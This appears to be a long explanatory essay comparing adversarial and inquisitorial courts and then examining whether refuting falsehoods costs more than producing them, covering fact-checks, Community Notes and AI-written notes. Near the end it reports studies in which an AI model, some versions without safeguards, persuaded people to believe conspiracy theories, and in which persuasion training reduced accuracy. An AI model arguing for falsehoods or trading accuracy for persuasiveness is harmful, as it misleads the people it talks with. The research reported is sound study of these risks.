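The change arose because students on the weaker side kept buying facts after their opponents had stopped, which made the weaker side look stronger. In the unbalanced case, a lawyer on the weaker side who faced another client's lawyer bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 helped her. Her opponent bought 17, of which about 13 helped him. If each showed only the helpful facts, the judge would see a balance of about 35–65. If both had bought the same number, the balance would have stayed at 25–75.

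Whether this makes the judge more accurate depends on how well the facts found early represent the whole. The extra searching corrects a misleading impression if those facts happened to understate the weaker side's case, but if the case really is weak, the judge gets too favourable a view of it, a drawback Lind and colleagues acknowledge. The judge would still see more evidence for the stronger side, so the change matters most in criminal cases, where a small advantage in the evidence isn't enough to convict.

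When only one side had a lawyer, the judge's view of the facts always shifted towards that lawyer's client. A balanced set of facts looked 60–40 to the judge, and a 75–25 lead looked 88–12. This is a reason not to pair a partisan lawyer on one side with a neutral official on the other, unless the court wants to favour the partisan's client. Lind and colleagues suggest that a country might want to favour criminal defendants in this way.

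Diamond and Zeisel doubt that busy lawyers behave like these students, who each had only one case. A public defender with forty clients might respond to unfavorable early evidence by arranging a guilty plea and spending her time on a case she could win.

### Does hearing two presenters reduce bias?

In an earlier experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested Fuller's claim about hasty judges. They first led half the students acting as judges to expect the defendant to be guilty, by telling them about a series of cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful. All the students then heard 50 statements about a similar fight, 25 for each side. Some heard all 50 from one person, and others heard 25 from a prosecutor and 25 from a defence lawyer.

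Students with this expectation convicted less often when they heard two presenters. For students without it, the number of presenters made no significant difference. This supports Fuller's view that opposed presentation counteracts prejudice, but doesn't show that such presentation leads to more correct verdicts.

Damaska explains why. The case had no right answer to compare with the verdicts, so the students who followed their bias may have been the ones who decided correctly. The students also had to accept all the statements as true, so they never judged whether a witness was lying or mistaken. And the judge in the inquisitorial version only listened, although inquisitorial judges differ from adversarial ones mainly in questioning witnesses. Diamond and Zeisel similarly complain that some of the inquisitorial procedures in this series of experiments were parodies of real ones.

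### Who knows about the hidden fact?

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek avoided some of these problems in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). In their experiment, one party, called Mr. Right, deserved to win, and the other, called Mr. Wrong, deserved to lose. Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and the judge listened until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the judge controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

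The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew about the fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

A likely explanation is that an opponent investigates well only if he knows roughly what to look for. When Mr. Right had a clue, he knew more than the judge and had a strong reason to keep asking questions. Without one, he could ask only general questions, and the adversarial judge could not step in when he failed. The driver injured by faulty brakes, who doesn't know about the manufacturer's internal memo, is in the same position.

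This makes the rules about sharing documents very important. American civil courts let each party demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before trial, which can take months or years in a complicated business case. The process may turn up a memo that a litigant didn't know existed.

Shin's model predicts that when the decisive fact stays hidden, a judge who hears opposed parties will do better than an inquisitorial judge, because she can learn from the silence of the party more likely to have evidence. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that the people playing judges did not reason this way. In the version they published in 2004, inquisitorial judges were more accurate than adversarial ones when the fact stayed hidden.

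Adversarial judges were also more likely to divide the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicted. If 100 is at stake and all of it belongs to one party, a judge who splits it is always wrong by 50. A judge who gives it all to the party who seems more deserving is wrong by 40 on average if they choose correctly 60% of the time. Splitting protects the deserving party from losing everything, but it is less accurate on average whenever the judge would choose correctly more than half the time.

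### Cross-examination

John Henry Wigmore, the author of a leading American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". A little later, he warned that a lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood", a passage his admirers tend to leave out. Langbein called Wigmore's praise "nothing more than an article of faith". *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) quotes all three remarks.

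There is little direct evidence about how often each of these happens, so Fluet and Lanzi modeled what a self-interested cross-examiner would do. In their model, the parties have hard evidence, and cross-examination gives the court an imperfect indication of whether a witness has hidden some of it.

In a simplified example of the main result, the plaintiff in each of 100 lawsuits shows a favourable document and the defendant has nothing to show in reply. Seventy of the plaintiffs are hiding nothing and deserve to win, while the other 30 are each hiding a second document that would defeat their claim. The court can't tell the cases apart, so without cross-examination it decides all 100 for the plaintiff and makes 30 mistakes.

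The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to look dishonest. More aggressive questions embarrass more of them, but if nearly all were embarrassed, the court would stop taking embarrassment as a sign of dishonesty. She does best with questions just aggressive enough that a plaintiff embarrassed by them is as likely to be honest as dishonest. The court then decides against him, because he has to show that his claim is more likely true than not.

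Suppose 25 of the dishonest plaintiffs and 25 of the honest ones fail. The court has avoided 25 mistakes and made 25 new ones. If the plaintiff's own lawyer can re-examine him, she will ask the questions that the cross-examiner was careful to avoid. Suppose her questions save 15 of the honest plaintiffs who failed and 5 of the dishonest ones:

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who lose | Dishonest plaintiffs who win | Mistakes |
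|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Cross-examination only | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the model, cross-examination alone shifts mistakes from one party to the other without reducing their number, because the cross-examiner keeps pushing until the court gains nothing from listening to her. Re-examination reduces mistakes because it separates plaintiffs who only looked bad from those who were probably hiding something.

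Cross-examination also discourages both sides from looking for evidence. The plaintiff gains less from finding a good document if the other side may discredit him anyway, and the defendant has less need to find one if he can win by attacking the plaintiff's. In a numerical example, Fluet and Lanzi find that introducing cross-examination lowers the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence from 86% to 79%, and the defendant's from 50% to 31%. The cross-examiner discredits 85% of the plaintiffs who are hiding something and 44% of those who aren't.

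Re-examination doesn't completely solve this problem, since an honest plaintiff may still lose. The whole procedure makes the court more accurate only if the information from questioning helps it more than the evidence nobody looked for would have.

Judges can also re-examine a discredited witness by asking her to explain herself. American universities have debated a similar arrangement for hearings on sexual assault. Under one proposal, the accused student would submit his questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask only those most likely to clarify the case.

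The model leaves out one of the main reasons lawyers give for cross-examination, which is to catch witnesses who lie outright. A witness who has invented a story must keep inventing details as the questions continue, and may contradict himself. Cross-examination could be more valuable in such cases than the model implies. The result also assumes that the cross-examiner chooses how aggressive to be, so a judge who stops unfair questions could prevent some of the harm.

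### Witnesses and experts who take a side

Lawyers influence the evidence before cross-examination begins. In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (1980), Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar tested whether a lawyer's interview can change what an honest witness says. Students watched a film of a fight. Another student then interviewed each witness, acting either as a lawyer for one of the fighters or as a neutral lawyer. A week after the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

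In two studies, one with 52 witnesses to a fight and the other with 51, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer picked up his bias and gave testimony that favoured his client, even though they had no stake in the outcome. That testimony then biased the decisions of people who knew nothing else about the fight and had to judge who was responsible.

The effect depended on the lawyer's personality. Partisan lawyers who scored low on a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate people, often ended up with testimony that hurt their client. The lawyers were untrained students, and professionals might have a stronger effect, but a real trial would have safeguards that the experiment lacked.

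This kind of bias is hard to undo by questioning the witness. Damaska explains that a witness may fill gaps in his memory with whatever he thinks the lawyer expects, and later be unable to tell the additions from what he saw. He can then pass cross-examination because he is sincere. If each side has prepared several witnesses, their biases may partly cancel, but many trials depend on a single eyewitness. An inquisitorial judge's questions can also distort a witness's memory, though probably less if she has no side to favour.

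Expert witnesses also tend to favour the side that hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They told some that they were working for the prosecution and others the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous on two standard tests.

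The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have given a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The effect was clearer on a test of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised test, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

In real trials, lawyers also choose their experts. Studies of actual cases have found the same pattern, but they can't show whether experts adjust their opinions after being hired or lawyers hire experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* examines this question. Murrie and colleagues assigned the sides themselves, so lawyers' choices can't explain their result. In a real trial, both effects could together widen the gap.

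Being careful doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each participant that they were working for the defence, for a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or for the court. Half the participants had to use a table to compare every piece of evidence with every possible explanation, a method developed for intelligence analysts.

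The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly, so the bias was weaker than in the American experiment. But participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the prosecution did. Filling in the table made no significant difference. Earlier attempts to reduce the bias by asking people to consider alternative explanations had also mostly failed.

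Langbein proposed that the court choose the expert. He wrote that American trial lawyers called expert witnesses "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune. A court-appointed expert has no client to please, but if she makes an honest mistake, there may be nobody else in court who knows enough to notice. Two partisan experts can at least criticise each other's work, if both sides can afford one.

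### How much difference does a lawyer make?

Since 1993, Philadelphia's courts have assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers appointed by a judge. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares the outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005 to measure how much a verdict depends on the lawyer.

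Having a public defender reduced the murder conviction rate by an estimated 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. Lawyers were assigned regardless of the strength of the case, so the public defenders can't have achieved this by choosing easier clients.

The differences between the two groups as originally assigned were smaller:

| Outcome | Assigned to appointed lawyers | Assigned to public defenders |
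|---|---|---|
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

They were smaller because many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59% of those assigned to a public defender still had one at the formal arraignment, and 16% of the others had one by then, so the assignment changed the type of lawyer for about 44% of defendants. Dividing the difference in prison time, 1.16 years, by 0.44 gives about 2.7 years for each defendant whose lawyer changed, or 24% of the average.

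The same calculation for murder convictions gives a reduction of only about 9%, and the difference of 2.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 19% estimate comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences among defendants and among their cases. The evidence about sentences is therefore stronger than the evidence about verdicts.

Anderson and Heaton attribute much of the gap to money and organisation. Public defenders had salaries and worked in pairs with investigators. An appointed lawyer received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, however long the preparation took. Lawyers in comparable federal murder cases spent a median of 436 hours preparing, and at that rate, $2,000 would come to less than $5 an hour. Because there was no limit on how many cases they could accept, some lawyers took on more than they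 could prepare. This is close to what Diamond and Zeisel expected of lawyers with too many clients. (Anderson had himself worked for the public defenders' organisation until 2004, although in a different unit.)

If the lawyer changes the verdict, some verdicts must be wrong. The assignment should have produced two groups with about the same proportion of murderers, so a court that always found the truth would have convicted about the same proportion of each. But the figures don't show which group had more wrong verdicts. The defenders may have saved innocent people from prison, or helped guilty people get a lighter punishment than the law intended.

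The second table row suggests that the lawyers mostly affected how serious a crime defendants were convicted of and how long they spent in prison, since nearly the same proportion of each group was convicted of something. Public defenders' clients were also more likely to plead guilty, so some of the benefit probably came from negotiating with prosecutors, where no judge compares the two sides' evidence.

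It would be useful to know whether lawyers matter less in inquisitorial courts. A judge who investigates could look for a witness that a lazy lawyer forgot, but the defendant would then depend more on the diligence of a judge he can't replace.

### Why wrongful convictions don't settle the question

The number of wrongful convictions that a country discovers depends on how hard people look for them, so comparing these numbers does not reliably show which system convicts fewer innocent people.

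Suppose two countries each convict 10,000 people. In one, 300 are innocent, but courts rarely reopen cases and only 30 are cleared. In the other, 100 are innocent, and an active appeals system clears 50. The second country convicts a third as many innocent people but has more known wrongful convictions. To rank the two countries by accuracy, one would also need to know how many wrongful convictions remain undiscovered.

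Wrongful convictions are also just one kind of error. A court can avoid them by acquitting everyone. If it demands stronger proof, it will convict fewer innocent people and acquit more guilty ones, and the total number of mistakes may rise. Damaska warns against confusing a procedure that makes fewer mistakes with one that replaces wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals.

Even a complete list of innocent prisoners would not isolate the effect of the trial. Many American defendants plead guilty without a trial. Countries also differ in their police, prosecutors, laws and types of crime, and in the proportion of defendants who are innocent. A court that receives only strong cases will convict few innocent people under almost any procedure.

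Reforms within a country don't clearly show whether adversarial courts find the truth more often. Adversarial ideas have inspired major reforms in Latin America, as *The Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide and the Interplay of Nationalism and Universalism* notes, but these reforms often gave prosecutors new powers and replaced written files with public hearings at the same time. This makes the effect of any one change hard to isolate. Researchers can measure whether trials became faster or convictions more common, but neither figure shows whether verdicts became more accurate.

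### What courts want besides the truth

Courts give up some accuracy for other goals. A judge may exclude a murder weapon because the police found it in an illegal search. A lawyer whose client has privately confessed must usually keep the confession secret. Both rules can hide the truth from the jury, but they discourage illegal searches and let people speak honestly to their lawyers.

Monroe Freedman, an American legal ethicist, argues that an essential function of the adversary system is to maintain a free society centred on individual rights. On this view, a defence lawyer protects her client from the state even when he is guilty, so the accuracy of the verdict isn't the only measure of her work. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, defended adversarial procedure because, according to Parisi, he thought that the people who bear the costs and benefits of a lawsuit should control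 it, and that giving judges more work would expand the public sector.

Courts also need people to accept their decisions. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that participants in the experiments by Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues preferred adversarial procedures, whichever system they were used to at home. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that students in France and Germany shared this preference with students in England and the United States. In one of the experiments, people preferred the adversarial procedure even before they knew which side they would be on. These were laboratory choices, however, and someone who had to pay for her own lawyer might choose differently.

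## Does it cost more to refute a falsehood than to produce one?

Refuting a falsehood often takes more effort than producing it, but the difference varies enormously, and sometimes producing the falsehood takes more. In January 2013, after watching a television debate between former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call his remark Brandolini's law.

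The claim that bullshit takes ten times as much energy to refute as to produce is an adage rather than a measured result. In *Brandolini's Law*, Itamar calls it a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and suggests a weaker version that holds more often: bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

Older writers made similar complaints. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it". Interesting Literature's *Who Said, 'A Lie Is Halfway Round the World Before the Truth Has Got Its Boots On'?* (2021) treats this as an early example of the saying in its title, which is often credited to Winston Churchill without evidence. The French free-trade economist Frédéric Bastiat admitted in *Economic Sophisms* (1845) that his opponents had a marked advantage, because they could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed a long, dry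 dissertation to show that it was only half true.

### Finding, explaining and reaching

Showing an audience that a claim is false takes time, skill and attention. Somebody has to find the error, explain it to people who haven't noticed it, and get the explanation to those who heard the claim. Bastiat was complaining about the effort of explaining, and Swift about the difficulty of reaching people in time.

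Finding the error can take a lot of work. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a YouTube video about Covid-19 that he said a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. He had to check every claim, interview experts and write something readable. If he worked eight hours a day, he spent almost 100 times as long as the importer. But a mathematician can often reject a bad proof of a famous conjecture in minutes, even if its author spent years on it.

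An error can also be easy to find but hard to correct in people's minds. Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University, had become known for clever studies of how people eat. In 2017, three critics reported about 150 inconsistencies in four of his papers, which they had found largely by checking whether the published numbers were arithmetically possible. The checking took much less work than producing the studies. Persuading journals to retract his papers took longer, and many people who had picked up his dieting advice probably never heard about the errors.

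Brandolini's law may seem truer than it is because most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody has to refute it. The falsehoods that critics spend time on have already spread, often because they are hard to check or because people want to believe them.

### When critics can reuse a rebuttal

Suppose a false claim takes 1 unit of effort to make and 10 to rebut, and a liar and a critic each have 100 units a week. If every claim is new, the liar makes 100 claims a week and the critic rebuts 10, so the number of unanswered claims grows by 90 a week.

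If the liar instead makes the same claim 100 times, the critic can answer every repetition with one rebuttal. The critic has then spent 10 units, or 0.1 per repetition, while the liar has spent 100. The critic has spent less than the liar once the liar has made the claim more than ten times.

This assumes that posting the rebuttal again is free and that repeating the claim is as much work as inventing it. The result changes a good deal under other assumptions:

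| Cost of making the claim each time | Cost of posting the rebuttal each time | Times the liar must make the claim before the critic has spent less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | More than 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | More than 20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | More than 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The critic never spends less |

The last row is probably closest to social media, where a repost takes one click. The critic does better if something delivers her rebuttal automatically, such as a label that appears wherever the claim does. On Wikipedia, she can often undo an error about as easily as someone else added it.

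A fraudulent 1998 paper made famous the claim that vaccines cause autism. Extensive research since then has found no such link, and anyone can cite that research in a sentence, as often as needed. Yet many people still believe the claim. Reusing a rebuttal saves critics the work of finding and explaining the error again, but they still have to reach believers and be trusted by them.

### Flooding an opponent with weak claims

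A dishonest advocate can keep opponents from reusing refutations by making many different claims. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this technique the "Gish gallop", after Duane Gish, a creationist known for using it in debates about evolution.

Suppose two advocates have ten minutes each. The first makes 20 weak claims, spending 30 seconds on each. The second needs two minutes to refute a claim, so can answer only five, leaving 15. A sceptical judge gives each of those 15 only a 10% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is true is still 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If the first advocate needs only one sound claim to win, the judge has good reason to decide in his favour, even though she thinks each claim is probably false.

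An advocate's opponent can do better by choosing at random which claims to answer. If she picks the five easiest, the judge learns little about the rest. If she picks five at random and all of them turn out to be false, the judge should put little trust in his other claims, because that outcome is 1,024 times as likely with an advocate who is right 20% of the time as with one who is right 80% of the time. The judge might still mistakenly count the unanswered claims in his favor, as if silence meant agreement.

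A rule that makes each side name its three best claims would also help, because it removes the advantage of making many claims. But it wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument, which is a single long, false argument whose flaw nobody can feasibly find.

### One decisive error

In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, Elliot Temple, who writes about the philosophy of knowledge, argues that criticism is easier than proof, which sounds like the opposite of Brandolini's view. His reason is that a proof has to deal with every possibility, while a criticism needs only one error or counterexample. For example, a single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but a million black ravens would not prove it.

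A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that people can criticise a criticism too. To know that an objection is decisive, one would have to know that nobody will ever find an answer to it. A person who believes that all ravens are black might, if shown a white one, say that it isn't a raven or that somebody painted it.

Temple and Brandolini can both be right, because Temple compares refuting a claim with proving it, while Brandolini compares refuting it with asserting it. Refutation may take less work than proof but more than assertion. A critic therefore has an advantage when the audience expects proof, and a disadvantage when it accepts assertions until someone disproves them.

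How much one error damages an argument also depends on the argument's structure. When a conclusion needs all ten steps of a calculation, a critic only has to find an error in one, but refuting one of ten separate reasons for a conclusion leaves the other nine. A Gish gallop consists of separate reasons, so decisively refuting any one of them achieves little.

The audience must also be able to recognise the error, as in Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability, and the advocate must not be able to repair the argument easily. If he can call any inconvenient document a forgery, he can answer each otherwise decisive objection with one more sentence.

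### Does false news travel faster?

The best-known evidence for Swift's complaint comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated between 2006 and 2017. They traced about 126,000 cascades, each an unbroken chain of retweets from one tweet, involving about 3 million people in total.

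True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after adjusting for differences between the accounts that posted them. People who spread false stories had fewer followers, and automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so neither follower counts nor automation explains the difference.

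Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty may be part of the explanation. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Someone who invents a story can choose the most surprising version.

False stories also passed through longer chains of people, which suggested that they might spread differently. In *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. False news apparently spreads in much the same way as true news but is more infectious.

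A modest difference in a story's infectiousness can greatly change how many times it is shared. If each person who shares a story leads *R* others to share it on average, and *R* is below 1, one post produces an average of 1/(1 − *R*) shares in total, including the original. Raising *R* by 70%, from 0.5 to 0.85, raises that total from 2 to about 6.7.

The sample included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to check. They rarely check routine news such as football results, so the true stories were probably unusual ones, and the findings may not apply to news in general. The study also measured sharing rather than belief. And it compared false stories with unrelated true ones, so it provides little evidence about what happens when someone refutes a false story.

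### Do corrections change beliefs?

Corrections usually change beliefs when people read them. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check increased the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading the false claim alone reduced it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the improvements were still detectable more than two weeks later.

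By these figures, one correction does far more good than one exposure to a falsehood does harm. However, many participants may have already heard the false claims, which would leave little room for another exposure to mislead them further. The researchers also showed participants the corrections directly, so the experiments leave out the effort and expense of reaching an audience.

Other corrections fade faster. John Carey and colleagues, in *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada* (2022), found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs, especially among the groups most likely to hold them. But when the researchers questioned the same people again later, the effect had not lasted, even for those who had read several fact-checks. Fact-checkers may therefore have to reach the same people repeatedly.

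People can also accept a correction and still reason from the false claim. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less often if the correction gave another cause for the fire. Refuting a falsehood can therefore take more work, because a critic may also have to find out what actually happened.

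### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), is meant to show corrections to people as they read the false claim. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Somebody nearly always objects to a misleading post quickly. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of the misleading posts it examined had a fact-checking comment before anyone wrote the first Community Note. But in a small comparison sample, 79% of posts that nobody had tried to annotate also had a fact-checking comment within two hours. So readers can't conclude much about a post just because somebody has objected to it.

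Notes take much longer to appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and the ratings took another 7.2 hours to produce a verdict. About 88% of notes never got a verdict.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay on reposts in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. Using posts from October 2022 to June 2024, they compared those whose notes appeared with similar posts whose proposed notes never did. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 61.2% relative to the comparison posts. The reduction grew from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth. It was smaller for political posts and for accounts with many followers.

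Notes reduced total reposts over 36 hours by only 14.9%, because most of the sharing had already happened. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts took 6.25 hours on average to collect half their reposts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the same notes would have reduced total reposts by 52.3% if they had all appeared two hours after the posts.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and, for each post with a note, built a comparison from posts without notes whose earlier popularity had followed the same path. Reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared and by 11.6% overall. Views fell less, by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall.

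Views are the better measure of how many people saw the falsehood, and a typical post with a note still got almost as many views as it would have without one. But people who see the post after the note appears also see the correction, so those later views do less harm.

Neither study could assign notes at random. Posts that earn a note may contain more obvious errors than those that don't, and readers might have stopped sharing them even without one. Both groups of researchers looked for this in the trends before the notes appeared and found no sign of it.

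A correction could also discourage people from posting falsehoods in future. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) looked for this effect in data that Chuai and colleagues had collected and didn't find it, although Chuai and colleagues did find that a note nearly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, by contrast, a $1 fine was enough to make most speakers tell the truth.

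### AI-written notes

AI makes both falsehoods and refutations easier to write. Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, though human ratings still determine which ones appear.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes' advantage was largest for health posts and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to cite.

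Only 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had asked for a note, so when a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first and collected more ratings. In this experiment, AI reduced the work of finding and explaining an error, but its notes still arrived late.

X has since given AI writers larger and earlier lists of posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer built by the team that runs Community Notes. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that appeared on X. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes appearing each day rose 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers.

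Someone still has to rate these notes. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* warned in 2025 that AI systems could write an unlimited number of notes and add to an existing backlog. The team at X responded by having its writer predict which notes would succeed and delete those with poor early ratings. As a result, its notes used only 22% of all ratings, and each successful note needed a little over a quarter as many ratings as a successful note from other writers. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found a similar difference, with 304 ratings for each successful AI note and 908 for each successful human one.

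The ratings did not arrive much faster, though. According to R Street's figures, the median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. A post has typically collected about half its reposts by then.

Adding human help to AI notes has so far made this worse. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that an AI system drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. The suggestions improved the notes, but few people rated them:

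| Note written by | Share rated helpful | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 9.0% | 23 |
| An AI system | 14.1% | 12 |
| An AI system, revised after people's suggestions | 1.8% | 5 |

The revised notes were mostly on posts that had no other notes, and those posts may have been harder or less popular, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But only about 41% of the people who rated a first draft came back to rate the second, so each revision depended largely on new raters.

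A note can also be rated helpful without being true. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers arrived. The new AI writer learns from what raters have liked in the past, so it could in principle learn to write notes that are convincing and wrong, although requiring agreement between people who usually disagree makes this harder.

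### AI that argues with one person at a time

Personal conversation probably takes a human critic more effort than any other way of refuting a falsehood, but AI can now do it with little human effort. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested such conversations in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo aimed at changing their minds, while others discussed an unrelated subject with it.

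The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false. The drop in belief was striking because conspiracy theorists have a reputation for ignoring evidence. One possible explanation is that each believer has different evidence in mind. A general article can't answer all of it, and few human experts would have the patience or knowledge to.

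Later experiments supported the idea that evidence changed people's minds. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025) that the conversations reduced belief about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So people were probably not just deferring to a machine that seemed neutral.

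None of this showed that truth had an advantage, because the AI had always argued for the true side. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for it or against it. A version without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar results. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory.

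The same AI argued both sides, so skill and resources were equal, and truth had no measurable advantage. But when the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A later conversation could also reverse the beliefs the AI had created. Truth's advantage seems to have depended on preventing the advocate from making things up, which is similar to what hard evidence does in the economic models. But each participant heard only one side at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an honest AI could answer a dishonest one.

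Training an AI to be persuasive may also make it less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Models became more persuasive largely by including more factual claims in the conversation, and accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose.

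This resembles a polite Gish gallop. A person chatting with a well-informed model can't check twenty statistics, so their number may impress her. The finding doesn't mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones, since a model that produces more claims may simply run out of good ones. But if nobody is checking, an advocate loses little by adding doubtful claims to sound ones.

### When checking becomes cheap

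Mathematics shows how much machine checking can change the balance between producing and refuting claims. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Producing a manuscript now took very little human effort, and mathematicians could not have read them all as fast as the model produced them.

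About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs, and it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, however persuasive the surrounding text is. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one in the manuscript, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

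Lean makes proofs easier to check partly by moving work to the author, who has to spell out steps that a human reader would accept without comment. This used to take so much effort that few mathematicians did it. An AI model can now do much of the work, so a reader can reasonably ask for the Lean code before spending any time on the argument.

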